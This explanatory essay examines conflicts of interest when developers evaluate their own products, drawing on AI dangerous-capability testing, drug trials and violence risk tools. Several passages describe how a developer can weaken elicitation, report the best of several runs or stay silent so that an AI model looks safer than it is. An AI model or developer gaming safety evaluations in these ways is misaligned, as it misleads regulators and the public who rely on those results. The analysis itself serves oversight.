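# When developers produce the evidence that their own systems are safe

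## What developer-produced evidence is and why it raises a conflict of interest

Developer-produced evidence means test results that a product's developer produces, commissions or controls. Examples include a manufacturer's trial of its own drug and a psychologist's study of a risk questionnaire that the same psychologist designed and sells. Such evidence often strongly influences the decision to use a product, because few other people have tested it by then.

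In September 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could replace the handful of world-leading specialists whose help a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic had set that threshold itself. It also chose the tests, ran most of its evaluations in-house and concluded that the model fell short, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take an expert to catch. Outside experts took part in several of the tests, and Anthropic restricted access to the model's more sensitive biology abilities despite its conclusion, but the company was still judging a product it wanted to sell.

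### Who tests and who judges

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, separates three jobs: developing an evaluation, conducting it and interpreting the result. The jobs can overlap, since interpreting a result may require knowing a lot about how the test was built. Different parties can do these jobs, and most cases fit one of four arrangements.

In the simplest, the developer tests its own product with its own staff.

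A developer can also pay someone else to do the testing. The testers then have a different employer, but the developer has picked them and may also have set the question and kept a say over publication. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, a summary of their research on school programmes, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) group studies that developers ran with studies that developers funded.

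Sometimes an outsider reviews evidence that the developer has produced. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's evidence on the successor to Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the newer model remained below the same weapons threshold, but asked what kind of score would have put it above. A reviewer can catch weak reasoning but cannot examine tests that the developer never ran, or ran and left out.

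Finally, an outsider can run its own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, does this for AI models. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* listed the freedom to choose which risks to test as one advantage of being an outsider. It also described the science as too young for an independent test to certify that a system is safe.

An independent evaluator is a person or body that tests a product without owning it, selling it or answering to its developer. Independence comes in degrees. An evaluator may advise the people delivering a programme while measuring its effects, or add an analysis to a report because the developer read the draft and asked for one. A single set of results can also combine several arrangements. For one exercise on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic worked with an outside group, Frontier Design Group, which paired five biologists with people skilled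 in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Independent experts graded the plans and could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists'. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic then decided how much weight to give these results against the weaknesses found in other tests.

### Conflict of interest

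A person or organisation has a conflict of interest when it must judge or report fairly but stands to gain from one answer. The term doesn't imply misconduct. A judge who owns shares in a company on trial has a conflict of interest even if the ruling would be honest, and can step aside without admitting wrongdoing. Anthropic had a conflict of interest in the same sense over Mythos 5.1.

Some of these interests are financial. For the designer of a violence risk tool, good results help to sell manuals, coding sheets and training sessions, and can bring in research grants and paid work as an expert witness. A drug company that has spent years on its compounds needs some of its trials to succeed to recover its investment. AI companies charge for the use of their models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the price of the newer model as $8 per million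 tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $40 per million of output. A company earns no such fees from a model it does not release, and its valuation depends on what investors expect it to sell.

Other interests have little to do with money. A tool that performs well brings its designer recognition and promotion. Designers may also believe in their own methods. Someone who has spent fifteen years refining a technique has reasons to think it works, some of them good, and will be inclined to blame a disappointing result on a badly run study. Financial interests are easier to deal with because a journal can ask authors to declare them. It is much less clear how an author would declare a conviction, or what a reader should do with the declaration, since nearly everyone who studies crime prevention, for example, would like crime to fall.

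Some interests push against a flattering result. An AI company would suffer badly if a model it had cleared went on to help cause a disaster, and some developers look harder than anyone for harm in their own programmes because they fear somebody else will find it first. Outsiders' interests can push either way. A finding that a popular programme fails may attract more notice than a finding that it works, but an evaluator that depends on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to keep them happy, as Thurnherr and colleagues point out.

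### Why developers test at all

Developers produce this evidence themselves mostly for practical reasons. Thurnherr and colleagues observe that private companies have much of the expertise and data that AI evaluations require, and they list lower cost as another advantage of letting companies develop the tests. Some tests also require retraining the model or removing its safeguards, and companies are wary of giving outsiders that access before release, when competitors have not yet seen the product.

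Developers can also test their systems earliest. Anthropic evaluated several versions of Mythos 5.1 from different points in its training, including one without the usual safeguards against harmful requests. Outsiders can test at that stage only if the company gives them access. Developers in other fields have similar advantages. A drug's manufacturer is for some time the only party that has the drug, and the designers of a risk tool hold the records behind it and know how they meant assessors to score an ambiguous case.

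Another argument is fairness, since AI companies stand to gain the most from advanced models and so perhaps should bear most of the cost of testing them. Thurnherr and colleagues see risks in extending this argument from paying for the tests to performing them. Developers also do not always know the most. Governments hold classified information about biological and nuclear weapons that few private firms can use.

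### Three settings

Courts, prisons and psychiatric hospitals use risk tools to help decide whom to detain or release. With an actuarial tool, the assessor scores a fixed list of factors, adds up the points and reads a probability of reoffending from a table. With a tool for structured clinical judgement, the assessor works through a list of factors but uses professional judgement to rate the risk as low, moderate or high. To test either kind, researchers rate a group of people and record who offends over the following months or years. Studies by a tool's own designers tend to report better performance than studies by others, a pattern known as the authorship effect. Police forces and forensic laboratories also buy software whose vendors have tested it themselves.

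In drug research, a manufacturer that pays for a trial is called its sponsor. A typical trial compares patients who take the drug with patients who take a placebo or a rival treatment. Manufacturer-funded trials tend to favour the manufacturer's product more than other trials do, a tendency called the sponsorship effect. Medicine has done more than the other two fields to measure and regulate this problem.

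AI companies test new models for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making a weapon or attacking computer networks. The field is young, and the AI Security Institute has been building its team of testers only since November 2023. An AI company has an easier time if its model scores low on these tests, whereas the designer of a risk tool hopes for a high score.

### How researchers measure the difference

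A small table of invented figures is enough to explain the main measures. Suppose an assessor rates 200 people with a risk tool and then follows them for two years.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Rated low risk | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the people rated high risk, 40% reoffended, compared with 20% of those rated low risk. The risk ratio is the first share divided by the second, 40/20 = 2, so the high-risk group was twice as likely to reoffend. A ratio of 1 would mean that both groups reoffended at the same rate.

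Odds compare the number of people who reoffended with the number who did not. The odds are 40 to 60 in the high-risk group and 20 to 80 in the low-risk group, so the odds ratio is (40/60) ÷ (20/80), or about 2.67.

The diagnostic odds ratio compares the odds of having been flagged among people who reoffended with the same odds among people who did not. Of the 60 people who reoffended, the tool flagged 40 and missed 20, which gives odds of 2. Of the 140 who did not, it flagged 60 and cleared 80, which gives odds of 0.75. Dividing 2 by 0.75 gives 2.67 again. The two figures always agree for a table like this one, since both reduce to (40 × 80) ÷ (60 × 20), and researchers use the longer name when judging how well a test sorts people. A useless tool scores 1, and there is no upper limit. Many tools have three risk bands, so the analyst must first decide whether to count "moderate" as high or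 low, and that choice can change the result.

An odds ratio is easily misread as a risk ratio, and the two differ more as the outcome becomes more common. Suppose the rows contain drug trials instead of people, and 80 of 100 manufacturer-funded trials favour the drug, compared with 60 of 100 other trials. The odds ratio is again 2.67, but the manufacturer-funded trials are only 1.33 times as likely to favour the drug.

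A confidence interval shows how far chance alone might have moved a result. For the 200 people above, the 95% interval around 2.67 runs from about 1.4 to 5.0. With 2,000 people in the same proportions, it would run from 2.2 to 3.3. (Strictly, if researchers repeated the study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value.) The interval accounts only for chance, so a large study that left out awkward cases can produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

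Meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average that gives more weight to the more precise studies. Researchers can sort the studies into groups, such as those run by a programme's designers and those run by outsiders, and compare the groups' averages. When studies use different scales, such as two different reading tests, analysts first convert each result into an effect size. This is usually the difference in average score between the group that received the programme and the group that did not, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread.

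### Bias and fidelity

When developers' studies show better results on average, there are two main rival explanations.

One concern is that the developer's interest has biased the evidence, which can happen without fraud or even awareness. A researcher who hopes for a good result may choose a weak comparison, or keep analysing the data until the answer looks right. Another source of bias is selective reporting, which means publishing some results, outcomes or test runs and not others because of what they show.

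The other explanation, fidelity, is that designers get better results because they use their own product more correctly. They train the assessors, follow the manual and use the tool on the kind of people they designed it for. If so, their better results are genuine, and outsiders get worse ones because they use the tool less correctly.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If bias causes the gap, the gap should narrow when researchers fix the question, the method and the criterion for success before they know the results (prespecification), and narrow further if every study is published. If fidelity is the cause, those measures should make little difference, but the gap should close when outsiders train their staff and follow the manual as carefully as the designers do. This is difficult to check because many studies record too little about training.

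Mowshowitz's question about Mythos 5.2 is essentially about prespecification. Unless a company has stated in advance which score would cross the threshold, readers cannot easily tell whether its conclusion followed from the results. The AI Security Institute wants to specify such results in advance, but describes this as a longer-term ambition.

A prison service that uses a risk tool without the designers' help can probably expect results closer to the outsiders' figures, whether or not fidelity explains the gap.

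The two explanations predict opposite results in tests of dangerous AI abilities. Skilled testers tend to bring out more of what a model can do, so fidelity should lead a developer to report higher scores than an outsider would, while the developer's commercial interest favours lower ones. Superior technique would be a poor explanation if a developer's score for a dangerous ability was lower than an outsider's on the same model.

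Results from developers' and outsiders' studies can also differ for reasons other than bias or fidelity. Developers may have tested a later version of the product, studied different people or measured a different outcome. They may choose sites where the staff already seem competent, while outsiders may choose to study products they suspect do not work.

Wolf and colleagues ruled out one of these possibilities by comparing studies of the same school programme. Effects were on average 1.7 times as large when the developer had run or funded the study, after adjustment for other features of the studies and programmes. In the full paper, *Average effect sizes in developer-commissioned and independent evaluations* (2020), they conclude that this was not simply because developers evaluated more effective programmes. They also found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing findings. Independent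 researchers usually work for a government or foundation that expects a report whatever the results, while a developer can decide not to release one. Wolf and colleagues regard the cause as unsettled, and fidelity could still explain part of the difference, since a developer may deliver its programme better than a school would alone.

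## How much a favourable result from an interested party is worth

A reader often can't tell whether a developer's good result is biased or accurate, but still has to decide how far to believe it. Probability theory offers a way to decide, which is to compare how often a safe product would have led to the same report with how often an unsafe one would have.

### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a safe system passes a test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio of a pass is the first probability divided by the second, or 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. After a pass, a reader multiplies their odds that the system is safe by this ratio. Someone who thought the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe moves from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 4.5/5.5, or about 82%. A safe system fails with probability 0.1 and an unsafe one with probability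 0.8, so a failure multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 and takes the same reader from 50% down to about 11%.

A sceptic who started at 10% would reach only 33% after the same pass. Both readers multiply their odds by 4.5, so they can agree on how strong the evidence is while disagreeing about whether the system is safe. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, called one observation more favourable than another if it would leave anyone who wasn't already certain more optimistic, whatever their starting belief. He proved that this depends only on likelihood ratios. A test that safe and unsafe systems pass equally often has a ratio of 1, so a pass should not change anyone's belief about the system's safety.

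### Reporting the best of several runs

The ratio has to describe the reported result, which may be the best of several runs. Suppose the developer runs five independent versions of the test and reports the best result. An unsafe system fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so it passes at least one with probability of about 0.67. A safe system is almost certain to pass at least one. The ratio falls to about 1.5, and a reader who thought the system was 50% likely to be safe should raise that estimate to only about 60%.

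| Runs | Chance that an unsafe system passes at least once | Likelihood ratio of the reported pass | Belief in safety, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.75 | 73% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 20 | 99% | 1.01 | 50% |

The developer need not lie, since the reported pass really happened, but a reader who doesn't know about the other runs will go on multiplying the odds of safety by 4.5. All five results would have been far more informative than one. Five passes would multiply the odds by more than 1,800, while one pass and four failures would cut a 50% belief in safety to about 0.1%. In the second case, a reader who hears only about the pass might put the chance of safety at 82%.

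Readers can correct for selection if they know how many results there were. Milgrom described a salesperson who holds a known number of results and a buyer who has time for only a few. The salesperson shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. Milgrom suggested studying the case where the buyer can't verify how many results the salesperson holds, but did not pursue it.

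This kind of selection has happened on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by having people vote between two unnamed models' answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. To estimate the advantage, Cohere, an AI company whose own models are ranked on the site, entered two identical copies of one model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The gap was within each score's margin of error of about 20 points, so chance alone could move a model past four competitors.

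Cohere also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference, and a company does nothing wrong by releasing its better version. The published score will still tend to be too high, because choosing the higher score favours the version that benefited more from chance.

The figures in the table assume that the runs are independent, so an unsafe system that has failed once is no more likely to fail again. But five runs of the same questions on nearly identical models would tend to give the same result. In the extreme case, one unsafe system in five passes every time and the others never do. Repeating the test then gains the developer nothing, and the ratio stays at 4.5. Most real cases probably fall between 1.5 and 4.5. A developer gains more from repetition if it can vary the comparison,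 the outcome or the definition of success between runs.

Not every developer selects which results to report. Suppose half of them run the test once and report the result whatever it is, half report the best of five runs, and readers can't tell which developers did which. A reported pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, which raises a reader's belief that the system is safe from 50% to 69%. Developers who ran the test only once lose credibility because of those who didn't, so they have their own reason to want a way to prove they ran it once.

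### What silence means

A developer whose results are all bad could also publish nothing, but in theory this should not help. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may be vague but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If the seller promises at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best by giving the exact number.

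Economists call this process unravelling, and Milgrom reached the same result in a more general model. In the test above, a developer gains nothing by hiding a failure if everyone knows that it ran the test, because readers treat the silence as a failure and lower their belief to 11%, as they would if the developer had published the result.

The argument works only if readers know that there is something to disclose. In Milgrom's model the buyer can even check the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom recognised as an extreme assumption. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, when disclosing it would move the share price but not harm the business. As *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) explains, Dye's answer was that outsiders may not know whether a manager has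 any information. A manager who stays silent about bad news can then be mistaken for one who has no news.

In the running example, a developer whose system failed the test is better off saying nothing. Suppose that half of all developers have run the test, regardless of whether their systems are safe, and that those who passed say so. The silent developers are the ones who failed and the ones who never ran it. The developer of a safe system is silent with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the developer of an unsafe one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Silence therefore lowers belief that the system is safe from 50% to 38%, whereas admitting a failure would lower it to 11%. If only one developer in ten had run the test, silence would leave belief at 48%. Even if 95% had run it, silence would leave belief at 15%, still above the 11% for an admitted failure.

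A developer can't easily prove that it never ran a test, or that the results it has published are all it has. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of a trading record. Investors don't know when the record began, so a trader with poor early returns can leave them out and pretend to have started later.

A public register of tests can restore the conditions for unravelling. If developers must enter every test before they know the result, readers can see that a test took place and treat a missing result as a probable failure. They can also use the number of runs to correct for selection. Medicine has such registers for drug trials. The requirement also has to cover early and informal tests, because otherwise a developer could run an unregistered trial first and register only the tests it expects to pass.

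Readers also have to respond when results are missing. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* models investors who take silence as better news than it is, so companies feel less pressure to disclose and disclose less. Disclosure can also be expensive or reveal secrets to competitors. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises models with these drawbacks, in which only developers with good enough results publish. Silence is then weaker evidence of a bad result, because some silent developers have middling results.

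### When a worthless product is worth testing

The calculations so far use a fixed share of bad products. But developers choose which products to submit, and the standard for approval affects their choice. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, and Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, analysed that choice as a bet.

Let C be the cost of the test, R the value of approval to the developer and p the chance that a worthless product passes. The maker of a worthless product pays C and gets back p × R on average, so it loses money on average if p is less than C/R. For a trial that costs $20 million and an approval worth $1 billion, C/R is 2%. If worthless drugs passed 5% of the time, their makers would get back $50 million on average for each $20 million trial. At a 1% pass rate, they would get back only $10 million on average and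 would do better not to run the trial.

Approval is weaker evidence that a drug works when the reward is large enough to attract makers of ineffective drugs. In an example from Bates and colleagues, a trial costs $10 million, and ineffective drugs pass 5% of the time and effective ones 80%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 16. If approval brings in $100 million, makers of ineffective drugs would lose $5 million on average by applying, so they would stay away and every approved drug would work. If approval brings in $1 billion, they would gain $40 million on average, so they would all apply. With 20 ineffective candidates for each effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective, even though the trial is just as accurate.

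Bates and colleagues then examined simplified versions of the standards used by the US Food and Drug Administration, assuming trial costs of $50 million. If a drug must succeed in two trials, a placebo has a 0.0625% chance of approval, and submitting one loses money on average even if approval is worth $10 billion. If success in either of two trials is enough, which is looser than the agency's usual practice, the chance rises to 4.9%. Submitting a placebo would then earn $444 million on average if approval is worth the same $10 billion.

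Tetenov calculated that C/R is about 15% for an average phase III trial (the large trial that normally comes before approval), which suggests that ordinary standards are much stricter than deterrence requires. Bates and colleagues were more worried because they looked at unusually cheap trials and unusually profitable drugs. The two results are compatible because C/R varies from drug to drug. A single standard may be too loose for the most profitable drugs and needlessly strict for others, and extra strictness keeps some effective drugs off the market.

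The most doubtful assumption is that developers know whether their products work. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that drug companies seldom do. Suppose a company thinks its drug has a 1% chance of working. Seeking approval costs $20 million and approval is worth $1 billion, so C/R is 2%. If effective drugs pass 80% of the time and ineffective ones 2%, the company's chance of approval is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 2.8%. That chance is worth $28 million on average, so a company interested only in profit goes ahead. About 71% of the drugs that such companies got approved would be ineffective. A standard set exactly at C/R therefore deters companies that know their drug doesn't work, but not those that think it has a small chance of working.

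*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) points out that companies' attitudes to risk also matter. Bates and colleagues showed that the C/R limit still deters risk-averse makers of worthless drugs, but may also deter some risk-averse makers of good ones.

Repeated testing weakens the deterrent against testing worthless drugs only if the repeats are cheap. If approval is worth $1 billion and a worthless drug has a 1% chance of passing each trial, a company that pays $20 million per trial loses $10 million on average each time. But if only the first trial costs money, five attempts cost $20 million in total and give the drug a 4.9% chance of passing, worth $49 million on average.

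A developer could also watch the results come in and stop when they happen to look good. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows how a regulator can allow this safely. The regulator keeps a running score of the evidence, which starts at 1 and is designed so that a worthless drug's score averages no more than 1 whenever the developer stops. Such a drug has at most a 1 in 50 chance of ever reaching a score of 50, so a regulator that requires that score for approval has at most a 2% chance of approving a worthless drug.

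The basic calculation also leaves out what happens after approval. Bates and colleagues mention lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers who won't pay much for a drug with weak evidence. Suppose a worthless drug has an even chance of being exposed, which would cost its maker $1 billion. Approval is then worth only $500 million on average, and C/R rises from 2% to 4%. Heavy penalties can partly replace a strict test, but only if someone is likely to discover the truth. A drug that merely does nothing may be hard to expose, since patients get better or worse for many other reasons.

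### Looking for harm

The C/R rule assumes that the regulator controls how hard the test is to pass. When the developer controls it, the incentive depends on what the developer is trying to show. A sponsor that wants to prove a benefit needs a strong test, because a small or careless trial will probably miss the benefit. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), for example, the company chooses the size of its trial and pays for each extra patient, which can be worth the expense if the drug works. When a trial looks for harm, extra patients only make the sponsor more likely to find it. An AI developer that wants to report no dangerous ability has a similar incentive to test weakly, since weak elicitation lowers the model's score.

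If a drug causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients, a trial of 20 patients has an 82% chance of finding no cases, a trial of 100 has a 37% chance, and a trial of 300 has a 5% chance. A drug that never causes the side effect always gives a clean result, so the likelihood ratios favouring the harmless drug after a clean result are about 1.2, 2.7 and 20. The smallest trial is therefore the most likely to give the sponsor a clean result, but that result is also the weakest evidence that the drug doesn't cause the side effect.

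*Missing data as data* credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the rule of three, a statistical shortcut for interpreting a clean result. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from zero to about 3/n. A trial of 100 patients with no cases is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 3%. At that rate, about 5% of trials that size would have no cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule as part of the regulatory requirements for assessing side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

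The rule works only if the researchers would have noticed the harm. If they catch half of all cases, the limit for 100 patients doubles to about 6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions…*, a review of programmes for young people, found that 3 of 37 studies implied that no harm had occurred but didn't describe how anyone had checked.

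Deterrence is weaker here too, because a less thorough study costs less and is easier to pass. Suppose again that approval is worth $1 billion and the safety study costs $20 million, or 2% of that. If a drug harms 1% of patients, the study would need about 390 of them to bring the chance of a clean result below 2%, the point at which the expected gain from approval no longer covers the study's cost. A developer that could choose the study's size would have little reason to enrol that many, unless it feared that the harm might be discovered later.

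## Violence risk tools and offender programmes tested by their designers

Designers and outsiders have tested many of the same violence risk tools in similar ways, so their results can be compared to measure how much a designer's involvement changes the evidence. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023) report in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* that more than 400 tools exist for assessing violence and offending, though most of the research concerns a few of them.

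The Static-99 is an actuarial tool for men convicted of sexual offences. An assessor can usually score its ten items, such as age and the number of earlier sexual offences, from records. In the original version, a score of six or more out of twelve put someone in the high-risk band. The HCR-20, a tool for structured clinical judgement, lists 20 factors, ten about the person's past and ten about their current mental state and future circumstances.

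Professionals in at least 44 countries use such tools, according to In-Mind's *Risk assessment tools and criminal reoffending*. In the United States, they help decide whether a sex offender is placed in civil commitment, which can mean indefinite detention after a prison sentence. Canadian courts consider them when deciding on preventive detention, and Dutch courts when deciding on compulsory long-term psychiatric treatment. In a secure hospital, a rating can speed up or delay a patient's discharge.

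### The authorship effect

A 2013 meta-analysis compared designers' and outsiders' results for nine common tools. The researchers found 251 suitable studies from 1966 to 2011. Few reported the counts needed to calculate a diagnostic odds ratio, so the researchers asked the original authors for them and ended up with 83 studies. These contained 104 samples and 30,165 people, 31% of whom offended over an average of four and a half years.

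When the researchers counted everyone rated moderate or high as flagged, the diagnostic odds ratio was 6.22 in studies by the tools' designers (95% interval 4.68 to 8.26) and 3.08 in independent ones (2.45 to 3.88). The ratio alone doesn't determine how many people a tool flags, so the table below assumes that 310 of 1,000 people reoffend, as in the meta-analysis, and that the tool flags 80% of them.

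| | Designers' ratio (6.22) | Independent ratio (3.08) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, correctly flagged | 248 | 248 |
| Reoffended, missed | 62 | 62 |
| Did not reoffend, wrongly flagged | 270 | 390 |
| Did not reoffend, correctly cleared | 420 | 300 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 48% | 39% |

With the independent ratio, the tool wrongly flags 120 more people in every 1,000. A service could keep the number of wrongly flagged people at 270 by setting a stricter cut-off, but the tool would then identify only about 206 of the 310 reoffenders instead of 248.

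Twenty-five of the 83 studies had an author who had designed or translated the tool. None of the 25 disclosed this as a conflict of interest, although 6 of the 16 journals involved asked for such disclosures in their instructions to authors. Some authors may have made disclosures that the journals left out.

The designers' figure comes from only 12 samples, compared with 92 independent ones. No tool had more than three designer samples and three tools had none, so the researchers couldn't compare designers with outsiders tool by tool. The designers also tested structured clinical judgement more often (in half of their samples, compared with 28% of the independent ones), and those tools did better even in outsiders' studies. This explains only a small part of the gap, since designers reported higher ratios for both kinds of tool: 5.38 against 2.56 for actuarial tools, and 8.60 against 5.07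 for structured judgement. With so few designer samples, though, either difference on its own could be due to chance.

Designers also tended to study different people and outcomes. Three-quarters of their samples measured only violent offending, compared with 42% of the independent ones. Before any adjustment, the p-value for the authorship effect was 0.02, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if authorship made no difference. After the researchers adjusted for type of offence, ethnicity and age, the p-value rose to 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The estimated effect rose from 0.83 to 1.02 on the logarithmic scale of the analysis, but its margin of error also grew. Twelve samples are probably too few to separate the effect of authorship from those of three other factors.

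The result depends more on where the researchers drew the line between high and low risk. When they grouped moderate-risk people with low-risk people, the estimated effect fell by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from chance (p = 0.31). This is a serious weakness, because long detention presumably depends more on who is rated high than on who is rated moderate. Counting translators as designers also weakened the effect, to 4.45 for designers' studies against 3.04 for the others (p = 0.13). Translators often have some ownership of a tool in their own country, so if self-interest caused the gap, their studies might show it too, although their interest may be smaller.

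The researchers reported that the effect was specific to articles in peer-reviewed journals, but this is almost no evidence on whether designers publish their good results and leave out the bad ones. Only two of the designer samples came from outside journals, and their combined ratio was even higher, at 8.73, with an interval from about 2 to 37.

### The earlier dispute over allegiance

The argument had begun five years earlier, when Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini (2008), in *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?*, examined three actuarial tools, which were the Static-99, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide. The correlation between scores and reoffending, which is 0 for a useless tool and 1 for a perfect one, averaged 0.37 in studies by the tools' designers and 0.28 in independent studies. A tool usually does best on the data its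 designers used to build it, but the gap remained when Blair and colleagues left out the initial validation studies. However, they used only published studies, and they counted some people more than once because some samples overlapped.

Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had designed two of the three tools, replied in 2010 with "Allegiance or fidelity?". They reanalysed the research on their own tools, adding unpublished studies and removing overlapping samples. They also used a different measure, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't reoffend. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. They found similar AUCs in designers' and outsiders' studies.

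Harris, Rice and Quinsey's data were better in two respects, but they didn't test the difference statistically, and a gap of this kind is easy to overlook on the AUC scale. If 31% of people reoffend, correlations of 0.37 and 0.28 correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.73 and 0.67. Adding the unpublished studies could also have removed a real gap. If it did, selective publication would explain the original finding better than fidelity would. They didn't analyse published and unpublished studies separately, so their results don't show whether this happened.

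Guy's 2008 master's thesis, supervised by designers of structured-judgement tools, covered more tools and also found similar AUCs. Guy judged them similar because their 95% confidence intervals overlapped, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. For example, the intervals for AUCs of 0.70 (0.66 to 0.74) and 0.76 (0.72 to 0.80) overlap, but the p-value for the difference is about 0.04.

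The 2013 meta-analysis criticised the AUC for making tools look better than they are. But the AUC uses every score and needs no cut-off, whereas the meta-analysis's own result changed when the cut-off was moved. The published literature on these tools probably contains an authorship effect, but a factor of two is an uncertain estimate of its size.

### Evidence on bias and fidelity in risk assessment

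In *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, a commentary on the 2008 findings, Lilienfeld and Jones (2008) suggested the more neutral name "investigator effect" because nobody knew the cause. Fidelity was one possible cause, but designers might also check their data selectively. Researchers who look for coding errors after a disappointing result often don't after a pleasing one, so the errors that remain tend to make the tool look better than it is. Lilienfeld and Jones also described a researcher who reported several negative findings about the Rorschach inkblot test in a dissertation but apparently left them out of the published article.

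They proposed narrowing down the cause by checking whether the gap between designers' and outsiders' results is larger for tools that leave more to the assessor's judgement. If it is, the gap probably arises when people administer or score the tool. If it isn't, analysis and reporting are more likely sources. In the 2013 figures, designers' ratios were 2.1 times as high as outsiders' for actuarial tools and 1.7 times as high for structured judgement. This is weak evidence that the gap comes from analysis and reporting, but the numbers are small. The researchers suggested that actuarial tools have stricter rules, so their performance drops more when outsiders depart from those rules.

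Direct evidence on fidelity is limited. The 2013 researchers found no sign that assessors' training or agreement between assessors explained the authorship effect, but training was reported for only 37 of the 104 samples. The designers' results were very consistent with one another, while the outsiders' results varied far more than chance would produce. Uneven use of the tools could cause that variation, but so could the wider range of people outsiders studied.

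Some designers accept the gap and attribute it to more faithful use of the tools. Andrews, Bonta and colleagues (2011) examined the Level of Service tools, which Andrews and Bonta helped to create. Average correlations with reoffending rose from the 0.20s to the 0.40s with longer follow-up and stronger investigator allegiance to the tool. Andrews and colleagues suggested that allegiance reflects how faithfully an agency uses the tool and how well it supports its assessors. Bias would explain the pattern equally well, because the investigators most committed to a tool may be the most careful and also the most hopeful that it works.

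The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* describes an experiment by the psychologists Murrie and Boccaccini that gives cleaner evidence that interests can affect scores. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files with two common tools, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. Fidelity can't easily explain this, because the files and tools were the same. But the experiment tested expert witnesses. A prosecution expert wants a high score, whereas a designer wants an accurate one, so a designer's bias during scoring could make the tool look more accurate mainly if the assessors knew, or could guess, who had gone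 on to reoffend.

Experts can also present the same score differently. In *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues surveyed 109 experts who assess sex offenders for possible civil commitment. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting scores in ways that convey the lowest possible risk.

### Programmes meant to reduce offending

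A similar gap appears in research on programmes for offenders. A 2005 review began with 50 earlier meta-analyses. Twelve had tested whether results depended on the evaluator's influence over how staff delivered the programme, and 11 found larger effects with more influence. The reviewers then analysed 300 randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the programme, and found the same pattern. Developers reported large reductions in reoffending, while independent evaluators found no effect on average.

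The review called the two main explanations the "cynical" and "high fidelity" views. In 2009 the criminologist Manuel Eisner argued that researchers should take the cynical view seriously and look for signs of bias in developers' studies. He pointed to four programmes for children, teenagers or parents that had done well in their developers' studies but badly in independent trials.

Two of the four cases show how hard it is to choose between the explanations. Independent evaluators of Reconnecting Youth, a programme for teenagers at high risk of drug use, found that it increased harmful behaviour, and that the harm was greater where staff followed the programme more closely. If poor fidelity explained the bad results, the harm should have been smaller there. The developers' original study also had a basic flaw. Many more people refused to join the programme than the comparison group, and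 a harmful programme can look good if the people most likely to do badly refuse to join it.

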